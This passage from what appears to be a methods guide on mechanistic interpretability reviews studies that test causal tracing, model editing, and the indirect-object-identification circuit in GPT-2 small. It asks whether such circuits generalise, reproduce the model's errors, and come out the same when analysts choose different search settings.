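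They tested the idea with ROME, which edits one MLP's weights so that the subject's name retrieves a different fact. After the edit, GPT-2 XL preferred the new fact in virtually every case, and in 96.4% of paraphrases. Facts about similar subjects were mostly unaffected, with the share the model got right falling only from 78.1% to 75.4%. Edits to the middle layers generalised best, which the researchers took as confirmation that facts are stored there.

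In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where the model stores a fact, edits should work better in layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

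Those figures need some caution because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left tracing little to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most in a task designed to resemble it, in which they edited the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name.

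They suggest this happens because many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues explain it more specifically, showing that a ROME edit closely resembles an intervention along one direction in an MLP, so it too can work by activating a dormant path. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they could approximate ROME edits with such interventions, and almost all of the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part.

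Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where information about a fact is present as the model processes a prompt, and ROME does work better at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens. But they argue that where information is present and where an edit works best are different questions, so an answer to one can't confirm an answer to the other.

A useful control is to make an equally well-chosen edit at another location. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a chosen location. In their example, editing random locations could change behaviour as effectively as aligning the full model. If a case study reports a successful edit only at the location it proposes, the reader can't tell whether an edit elsewhere would have worked as well.

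### Averages that hide individual prompts

Meng and colleagues had also compared tracing with editing, but they averaged both over many facts, and the averages pointed to similar layers. Hase and colleagues found that for many individual facts, tracing pointed to other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 still worked.

The same problem can affect any intervention that researchers summarise with a single average. Suppose that strengthening a feature raises the score on 60 prompts by 3 points each and lowers it on 40 prompts by 2 points each. The average change is:

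(60 × 3 − 40 × 2) / 100 = +1

A paper could truthfully report that the feature raises the score, although it does the opposite on 40% of the prompts.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal post, describes two real examples. One was a sparse autoencoder feature whose average effect suggested it was important for John-and-Mary sentences in general, but it was involved in only one of the two possible orders of the names. The other was a steering vector tested on statements about gun rights. As the researchers increased its strength, the average response rose smoothly, but a significant fraction of individual responses moved the wrong way.

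In the first example, the claim only has to be narrowed to say that the feature matters for one type of sentence. The second is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to control a model, because a method that makes a substantial minority of cases worse could be dangerous even if its average effect is good.

The post recommends reporting the variance as well as the mean. It adds that a high variance can have several causes, and that testing one explanation after another until something fits would be a form of p-hacking (searching the data for a result that looks significant). Reporting the effect on every prompt, or at least the share of prompts on which it went in the expected direction, is more informative. If the prompts fall into obvious groups, such as different word orders, the researchers can report each group separately without searching for a pattern.

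### Moving a computation into another prompt

Case studies often combine several kinds of evidence that an attention head has a particular role. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) tested whether a head that passes the usual checks also passes a harder one. If the head's activation represents "add", then moving it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

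His clearest example is a set of questions about clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating five heads reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, cutting the probability to about 15% of its original value. The largest reduction on other kinds of question was 0.486. Probes could decode information about the task from the heads he selected. Restoring the most important head's normal activation while the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the effect of ablating that head. Many readers would conclude that this head helps determine which operation the model performs.

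Quirke then copied its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. But it rose by 1.338 when he copied the activation between two prompts that asked for the same operation. This control had no change of operation to transfer, so the patch must have carried something broader about the source prompt. Without the control, he could have reported that he had found the model's representation of addition.

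The study covered three models with seven to eight billion parameters and five kinds of question, including arithmetic, dates and comparisons. Quirke ran the full transfer test on roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type and found no clean transfer. He also tried a direction that clearly distinguished plus from minus in expressions such as (a ± b) × c. Adding it to Qwen's activations never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts to change plus to minus and 32 to change minus to plus, though in one of these two sets the intervention barely affected the output.

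A negative result like this is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when there is one. Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, he gave Qwen prompts that didn't specify the task and added a vector that other researchers had shown could supply it. The success rate rose from 27% to 80%. But the same vector never overrode an explicit instruction to do something else, which was the harder test he had used on the heads.

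For the second control, he trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. One developed a compact internal state for the operation, and changing that state made the model switch operations 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random change. The other two didn't develop such a state, so he couldn't use them to test the method. The successful test was also on the residual stream rather than an attention head.

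Quirke therefore doesn't claim that the larger models lack a portable representation of the operation, which might be in their MLPs, in the residual stream, or spread over many heads. But his results do limit what the more common tests can establish. If a case study shows only that removing a head harms addition and restoring it repairs the harm, then the model needs the head for those prompts, but the head may not represent addition.

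## Try the circuit on new prompts and on the model's mistakes

A proposed circuit usually comes with an algorithm that its many components are supposed to carry out. If the algorithm is right, a reader can use it to predict what the model will do with sentences nobody used to find the circuit, including sentences the model gets wrong. Researchers have tested such predictions most often on the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences about John and Mary.

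### The task and the algorithm

The task is called indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object of the sentence and John is its subject.

Wang and colleagues picked this task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a person can easily state an algorithm that solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (John, Mary, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
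3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

That is a sensible way to choose a first example, but it also introduces a selection effect. Many language model behaviors have no known algorithm this short, and the circuits behind them may be much harder to read.

The researchers generated their sentences from 15 templates, such as "Then, [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE]. [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". They filled the gaps with common first names, places and objects, and made a second version of each template with the first two names swapped.

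The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. The table shows what each group does on the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "and", record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", read from the first and record that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", read from "and" and record the repeat by another route |
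| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | At "to", read from "Mary" and raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", lower the score of the name they read from |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over if researchers ablate the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these groups by working backwards from the answer using path patching, a kind of activation patching that changes only what one head sends directly to another component. They also tested what individual groups do. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it read from a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

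The S-inhibition heads turned out to send two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it first occurred. The researchers replaced these signals with ones from altered sentences and found that a simple formula roughly fitted the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 if it belongs to an unrelated name. The formula gives 3.30 when both signals are correct and −1.32 when only the position signal is inverted, so in the second case the model prefers "John". GPT-2 small therefore relies more on where the repeated name is than on which name it is, which the three-step algorithm leaves out.

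The original study also found gaps in its circuit. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, which is how they discovered the backups. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and compared the resulting logit differences. The two stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the sets that produced the largest gap found some that left them up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

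The circuit also leaves the MLPs running without explaining what they do. When researchers ablate every MLP after the first layer, GPT-2 small ranks the wrong name above the correct one, so the MLPs matter.

### Repeating the second name

The algorithm has an obvious weakness. If Mary's name also occurs twice, step 2 removes both names and leaves nothing to output.

Wang and colleagues tried this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was only 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. This is good evidence that the model uses repetition, as the circuit implies. But the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three-quarters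 of the cases with the sentence about Mary, even though the algorithm can't choose between two repeated names.

Nainani and colleagues ran the circuit itself on sentences like these, which the original study had not done. They also tried sentences that mention Mary three times.

| Sentences | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
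| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit should have failed on the last two rows, but it did better than the model. With three Marys, the model's average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of the right name, while the circuit's corresponds to about 24 to 1.

This happens because the ablation replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. In the original circuit, the duplicate-token heads receive information from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary", because the original sentences had no second "Mary". So the ablation removes the evidence that Mary's name is repeated but keeps the evidence that John's is. Since John is always the wrong answer, this difference gives the circuit a clue that is absent from the full model.

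Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the subject's second mention. They saw it in individual heads, such as S-inhibition head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8). In the full model, this head reads about equally from the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it reads more than twice as much from "John". The original faithfulness test could not have exposed the problem, because its prompts repeated only one name.

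They next looked for the circuit the model uses on the new sentences. All 26 heads mattered again, and the researchers found no important new ones, but they had to add connections to carry information about the repeated "Mary". The two new circuits had 120 and 130 connections, compared with 110 in the original, so the overlap was 92% and 85%. Their faithfulness scores were 0.765 and 0.778. The researchers concluded that the circuit generalises surprisingly well.

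That conclusion is reasonable for the heads, which keep roughly the same roles, but less convincing for the algorithm. Once the circuit has information about both repeated names, some part of it has to choose between them, and "remove any repeated name" doesn't explain how. The best candidate the researchers found for that part is head 2.2, which tends to read from whichever name came first. Both the model and the new circuit also did better when the right name came first. The three steps alone give no reason to expect the order to matter.

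### One task, more than one mechanism

Name order may matter in the original sentences too. Wang's circuit averages over sentences where the right name comes first and sentences where it comes second. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, one for each name order.

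Many of the signals were the same in both groups, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". That signal can't identify the right name when it comes first, and in those prompts 9.9 used more general cues about structure and repetition. Franco and colleagues treat the labels as only suggestive, but the split into two groups doesn't depend on them, and it fits the earlier finding that the S-inhibition heads mainly send information about position.

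Circuits tend to be less faithful after larger changes to the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested versions of the task with three people instead of two, with different syntax, or with single letters in place of names. The researchers used an automatic method to find a circuit for each version, then ran it on the others. They counted a failure only if faithfulness fell by more than they would expect from sampling noise. Of the seven pairs of versions they tested in GPT-2 small, none transferred both ways, six transferred one way, and one didn't transfer at all. Across four tasks and three models, 43 of 136 pairs transferred both ways.

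This seems to contradict what Nainani and colleagues concluded, but the two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Nainani and colleagues also found that the original circuit was unfaithful on changed sentences until they added connections. They emphasised that the heads stayed the same, while the later study tested whether each circuit worked without modification. The later study also made larger changes to the sentences and used different circuits, each with 5% of the model's connections.

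A pooled score can hide a mixture of mechanisms. The same study showed this in Llama-3.1-8B by combining two unrelated tasks: adding numbers and remembering which object is in which box.

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Only 28% of the connections in the last row's circuit appeared in both of the single-task circuits, and nearly all the rest appeared in only one, even though the circuit looks like a single mechanism that handles both tasks. A good average over varied prompts therefore doesn't show that the model processes all of them the same way.

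### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small rarely prefers the wrong name, so its mistakes hardly affect an average over many prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 test sentences and found that the model preferred the wrong name in 884 of them. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of those sentences but reproduce none of its errors.

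They therefore scored agreement separately for sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. They tested Wang's circuit and three that automatic methods had found, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages.

| Circuit | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
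| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so when the circuit disagrees with the model's wrong answer, it picks the right name. Wang's circuit does this on about 85% of GPT-2 small's errors, which can't be seen from its faithfulness of 0.956 on the usual kind of average. An engineer who ran the circuit to find out why the model had made a mistake would usually find that the circuit didn't make the same mistake.

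The automatic methods search for a small circuit whose output probabilities match the model's, even when the model is wrong. The gap may exist because errors were too rare in the data to have much effect on the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half the total weight when they ran ACDC. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

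Confidence could also explain part of the gap. A model often makes mistakes when two answers have almost the same score, and a small difference between the circuit and the model can then change which answer is chosen. To control for this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer of similar confidence where they could, and recalculated the gap.

This changed very little for Wang's circuit, whose agreement was 94.9% on the matched correct answers and 14.8% on the matched errors. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap between correct answers and errors shrank from 57 percentage points to 40.

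Matching made much more difference on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit with 2% of the connections agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct answers on the harder ARC questions and 54.9% of its errors. On correct answers matched to the errors for confidence, agreement was 46.7%, lower than on the errors themselves. That circuit reproduces low-confidence answers poorly whether they are right or wrong, so its failure to reproduce errors is not a separate problem. But on the easier ARC questions, circuits in Gemma-2-2B with 5% to 20% of the connections still agreed with correct answers more than with errors after matching, by 15 to 21 percentage points.

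Some circuits do reproduce errors about as well as correct answers. In a task where a small model fills in documentation for Python functions, an EAP-IG circuit matched 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers. That gap is smaller than any in the table, but a small gap is encouraging only if both rates are high, and this circuit fails to match about a third of the model's outputs.

### What the missing heads were doing

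Zhang and colleagues then tried to repair Wang's circuit. Each head in it is active at only one position in the sentence, so they searched for other heads, or the same heads at other positions, that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors. They added 63 of these and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong.

| | Original circuit | With 63 additions |
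|---|---|---|
| Agreement on errors | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Agreement on correct answers | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Agreement overall | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that an overall score can obscure changes in opposite directions. The repaired circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so the total rises by only 31.

The improvement is larger than luck would give, since random additions of the same kind reached only 17% to 41%. The researchers also tried adding a constant to the wrong name's score, which reached 20% with the same loss of correct answers.

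The researchers traced how the errors arise. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara". The restored heads carry information about the bone, which affects how the S-inhibition heads read the second "Courtney". As a result, the name movers read more from the wrong name. To test this, the researchers kept the sentence the same but replaced what the restored heads had read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". The right name returned in 107 of the 137 cases. When they prevented the S-inhibition heads from responding to the change, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

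This partly vindicates Wang and colleagues. Their S-inhibition heads and name movers do take part in the errors, and in 120 of the 137 cases the original circuit reproduced the model's mistake when given the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads. The circuit lacked some of the information that influences those heads. For example, the algorithm doesn't use the object, yet changing "bone" to "snack" can change whom the model names as the recipient.

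The repaired circuit has 89 parts, which makes it much harder to understand than the one with 26. It still misses 56 of the 225 errors, and the traced examples come only from the errors it recovered.

### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

Researchers can also look for the sentences on which a circuit and the full model differ most. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested Wang's circuit this way on a million pairs of sentences. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the first sentence and replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the second.

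They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(w) is the probability that the model gives to a word w, and Q(w) is the circuit's, then:

divergence = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

The divergence is 0 when the circuit's predictions match the model's exactly. If the model gave one word a 100% chance, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a 55% chance, and a divergence of 8.83 would mean a chance of about 1 in 7,000.

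In their main test, the two sentences in a pair could mention different places and objects. The average divergence was 5.15, so the circuit did badly even on typical pairs. The researchers defend this harsh test by arguing that the algorithm doesn't depend on the place or object, so changing them shouldn't matter. But Wang and colleagues never claimed that their circuit would pass such a test, so a milder version, in which both sentences shared the same place and object, is a fairer test of the original claim. In that version, the average divergence was 0.59 and 99% of pairs were below 2.49, but the worst pair reached 8.83.

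The prompts where the circuit doesn't match the model look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives a necklace to someone. The model's top prediction for the recipient was "Stephen", but the circuit's was "Jacob" by a wide margin, and "Stephen" was not in its top three.

Eight of the ten worst sentences in the milder test involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although these were only three of the eight objects in the data. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic, but they haven't identified those parts, and some sentences about basketballs also had poor results. Zhang and colleagues later used a different method and also found that the object can affect the choice of name.

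The researchers also tested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and it did well. In the milder version of the test, its average divergence was 0.08 and its worst was 0.60. Even in the ten worst cases, its most likely answers were all valid years.

The object mentioned in a prompt can also change whether the model answers with a name at all. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) let GPT-2 small continue 300 sentences freely and counted a success only if the next word was the right name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In five runs with different random sentences, the failure rate for keys ranged from 75% to 93.3%.

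These failures aren't comparable with the 884 errors above, because any word other than the right name counts as a failure here. "The keys to the" is a common phrase, so the model may often have predicted "the" rather than the wrong name. Wang's logit difference compares only the two names, so it can't detect this. On the original sentences, the right name had an average probability of just 49%. The circuit is an explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", not of why it predicts a name at all.

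Explanations of a model's mistakes need the same causal tests as explanations of its successes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that a sparse autoencoder feature labelled as being about cryptographic keys was, on average, about 56 times more active when the model failed. But when they removed the feature, accuracy on the sentences about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature alone wasn't causing the failures.

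### Questions to ask of any circuit

A bad result on one of these tests rarely means that a circuit is worthless. It usually means that the claim should be narrower.

| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does faithfulness stay close to 1 on new wordings? | A low score limits the claim to the original prompts. A score well above 1 suggests that the ablation is helping the circuit. |
| Does the model do what the algorithm implies on prompts designed to defeat it? | The components may be right, but the algorithm is at best a summary of what they do on easy prompts. |
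| Do different groups of prompts give the same circuit? | The model may have several mechanisms, and each needs its own description. |
| Does the circuit repeat the model's errors, compared with equally uncertain correct answers? | It explains how the model succeeds, and nobody should use it to diagnose failures. |
| Are the worst cases on ordinary prompts still acceptable? | It describes typical behaviour and can't support a guarantee. |

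The number of prompts matters for the last two questions. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 random prompts are enough to find an upper bound on the divergence that holds for 99% of all prompts, with 95% confidence. But GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of these sentences, so all of its errors could fall outside that 99%. A random sample of 1,000 would contain only about nine errors. Researchers who want to study mistakes have to collect them deliberately, as Zhang and colleagues did by running the model on 100,000 sentences and keeping every error.

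After these tests, it is fair to say that GPT-2 small chooses between two names largely by detecting repetition, and that Wang's 26 heads account for most of this behavior on simple template sentences. This is still a substantial discovery about a real language model. The stronger claim, that the model finds the names, removes the repeated one and outputs the other, is a useful approximation, but it fails in some of the cases that readers would most want explained.

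## Check whether another analyst would find the same circuit

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads by hand, working backwards from the answer. Researchers now often use a program that scores or removes connections and returns what is left. Someone still has to choose the program's settings, and two competent people can have good reasons to choose differently. If their circuits differ, someone who reads only one of their papers can't tell how much of the explanation comes from the model and how much from the settings.

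*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with two peer-reviewed papers, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. In 2025, a third team found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for anyone to compare the results directly.

### The choices behind a circuit

Search programs treat a model as a network in which an edge connects one component to a later one that takes its output as input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each attention head's three inputs count separately. An analyst must make at least five choices to reduce these to a circuit.

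| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Search method | ACDC removes edges one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. EAP estimates the effect of every edge at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. EAP-IG averages those gradients over several steps between two prompts. |
| Ablation | Zeros, averages or values from another prompt |
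| Corrupted prompts | Change the names, their order, or both |
| Score | Logit difference between the two names, or Kullback–Leibler divergence over all possible next words |
| Size threshold | Keep ten edges, a thousand, or as many as it takes to reach a target score |

Three reasonable options for each of the five choices would give 243 combinations. An analyst may try several and stop when the circuit makes sense, without intending to cheat or noticing that it matters. If one setting in ten gives a circuit that happens to fit a neat story, the chance that at least one of ten independent settings does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The paper will then describe only that circuit and its setting. In 2011 the psychologists Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn called this problem undisclosed flexibility and warned that it lets researchers present almost anything as significant.

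Pruning comes at the very end of the analysis, but it can still change the circuit a lot. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) took attribution graphs of the kind used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, here for two small open models, and varied only how they were pruned. Parekh compared pruned graphs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number of different edges in both together. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Across nine pruning settings, the index averaged 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.33 share about half their edges. Parekh chose contrasting settings, some keeping few nodes but many edges and others the reverse, so the circuits found by two ordinary analysts might differ less.

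### Fifteen thousand ways to study one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices at once for GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. The grid combined seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, up to four ways of corrupting the prompts, four scores, three thresholds, two versions of the prompts and five random samples of them. Every option came from published code. Mahale also pre-registered the study, fixing the analysis and the criteria for each conclusion before the main run, and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome.

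One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contain most of it and how widely it spreads through the model. A company might file a statement like this under the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic.

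| Main location | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The main result is the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements. If n is the number of specifications that give a particular statement and N is the total, then:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

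The flip rate was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine statements is about 89%. Of the two most common statements, one places the behaviour in early layers and the other places it in late layers. An auditor who received both would reasonably conclude that at least one was wrong.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. Wang's circuit has heads in early layers that detect the repeated name and heads in late layers that write the answer, so two analysts could each find a different part of it. Size also explains much of the disagreement. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same statement, "early and distributed", and they make up most of the 41.1%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%. Random circuits of matching sizes had a flip rate of 42.3%, so the searches do find something that depends on the model.

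But the 27.5% figure includes those huge circuits that always agree, so it understates the flip rate for circuits small enough to read. Among circuits with 10 to 200 edges, the rate ranged from 34% to 58%, depending on size.

Mahale also found that the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, but the figure is this low partly because very small circuits were compared with very large ones. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their Jaccard index is just 0.001. The size counts show that in about 47% of all pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded 4% even if the larger circuit had contained the whole of the smaller one.

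Standardizing only one choice would not remove the disagreement. If every analyst used the same score, the flip rate would still be 59.4%, and agreeing on any other single choice would leave it above 70%. Drawing a different random sample of prompts made almost no difference.

The study covers one model and one task, and 52% of the surviving circuits came from one of the four scores. Mahale had pre-registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026. All the searches in the grid are automatic and come from one software library. The study doesn't retest the experiments Wang and colleagues used to work out what individual heads do, so it is much stronger evidence against trusting a single automatic search than against trusting their account.

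### Different edges, same computation

Two months earlier, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, had reached a more comforting conclusion about circuits that look different. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on sequences of unrelated words in which an earlier passage began to repeat. For example, a model that had seen "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C" should predict "D". They used four sets of words grouped by how common the words were, plus a fifth that mixed them. Three searches per word set in each model gave 75 circuits.

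In the largest model, circuits from different word groups had an average Jaccard index of only 0.37, and repeated searches within the same group scored only 0.39. Nearly all the difference between circuits therefore appeared even when the kind of word stayed the same, so the low overlap between groups is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The way ACDC removes edges helps explain this. Suppose either of two edges can carry the same information. Removing one changes little because the other still works, so the program discards whichever it tests first. The remaining edge is now essential, so the program keeps it. A small change in the prompts can affect which edge survives, and the two resulting circuits will then contain different edges even though they do the same job.

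Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. They added edges found only in one word group's circuit to a core that all the circuits shared. These edges improved performance on other groups 81% to 97% as much as on the group they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found for at least three of the five word sets recovered at least 99% of a full circuit's performance. The researchers also copied internal states between prompts with rare and common words, and in those four models the answer followed the copied state at least 94% of the time.

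As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for the two rules had an average Jaccard index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can evidently detect two mechanisms, at least in models built to have them.

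Many researchers test a circuit by keeping everything its components send out, including connections the search rejected, which can make the circuit look better than it is. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their shared core this way in the same study, its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher than when they kept only the selected connections. If a paper lists specific connections, readers should check that the faithfulness score comes from those connections alone.

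### What would reconcile the two results

The circuits in the grid might also be interchangeable, so Mahale checked whether they succeeded and failed on the same sentences. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of the sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits were not versions of one mechanism.

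Bayat Makou and colleagues report agreement of 78% to 93% for the four larger models, which hardly conflicts with a kappa near zero. Their circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The case that their circuits do the same computation depends on the experiments with added edges and copied states, which Mahale did not run.

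The studies also differ in which circuits they compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method, one kind of ablation and one threshold per model, and all their circuits from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. In Mahale's grid, accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did little better than guessing between two names. Circuits that barely do the task are unlikely to all do it the same way.

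Changing the search method can also have this effect in the Pythia models. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits of the same size as ACDC's. For the four larger models, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. Their result therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that repeated searches with one good method can find different sets of edges for the same computation.

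Someone could settle much of this by taking Mahale's circuits, keeping those that do the task well, grouping them by size, and testing whether edges found under one setting also help circuits found under another. If they did, the searches would be sampling one mechanism, and the statements about layers would describe it poorly. If they didn't, analysts using different settings would be finding different mechanisms, or parts of one mechanism that can't replace each other.

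### When the better circuit gets the lower score

An analyst who finds several circuits would normally choose the one with the best faithfulness score. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether that choice is reliable in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They ran four search methods on four tasks in pretrained language models, including the John-and-Mary sentences, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. They scored each circuit on 100 prompts by how closely its probabilities matched the full model's. Then they checked its answers on 100 new prompts, usually by how often it gave the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer was correct.

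When signals from outside the circuit were replaced with values from other prompts, the mildest test run, the better-scoring circuit gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method. The average loss in those pairs was only one or two percentage points. When the signals were replaced with zeros, the better-scoring circuit gave worse answers in 38% to 44% of pairs. A separate experiment used alternatives made by swapping edges in and out of the known circuit for predicting a later year. With zeros, the better-scoring circuit gave worse answers in 53% of those pairs, and the average loss was 25.5 points.

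Geng and colleagues attribute much of the problem to what they call context distortion. Components inside a circuit still read some of the signals that ablation replaces. A head that normally receives a cue about which name is repeated may instead receive a cue from another sentence that points to the wrong name. The head works as usual, but its input is misleading, so the circuit scores lower. A circuit that doesn't use the cue may score higher just because the replacement doesn't affect it.

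The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two circuits, as an example with invented figures shows. Circuit A matches the model's answer on 95 of 100 prompts, with a divergence of 0.1 on each, but misleading cues make it confidently wrong on the other five, with a divergence of 8 on each. Circuit B matches on 90 prompts, with a divergence of 0.3 on each, and is mildly wrong on the other ten, with a divergence of 1 on each. Circuit A matches more answers, but Circuit B has the lower average divergence, at 0.37 compared with 0.495.

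A: (95 × 0.1 + 5 × 8) / 100 = 0.495

B: (90 × 0.3 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.37

A lower divergence is better, so the score favours B even though A gives the model's answer more often.

To test their explanation, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the outside signals to their values in the full model. In 96 cases they found a restoration that corrected the ranking on both sets. In 60 cases it was enough to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the outside inputs to a single component.

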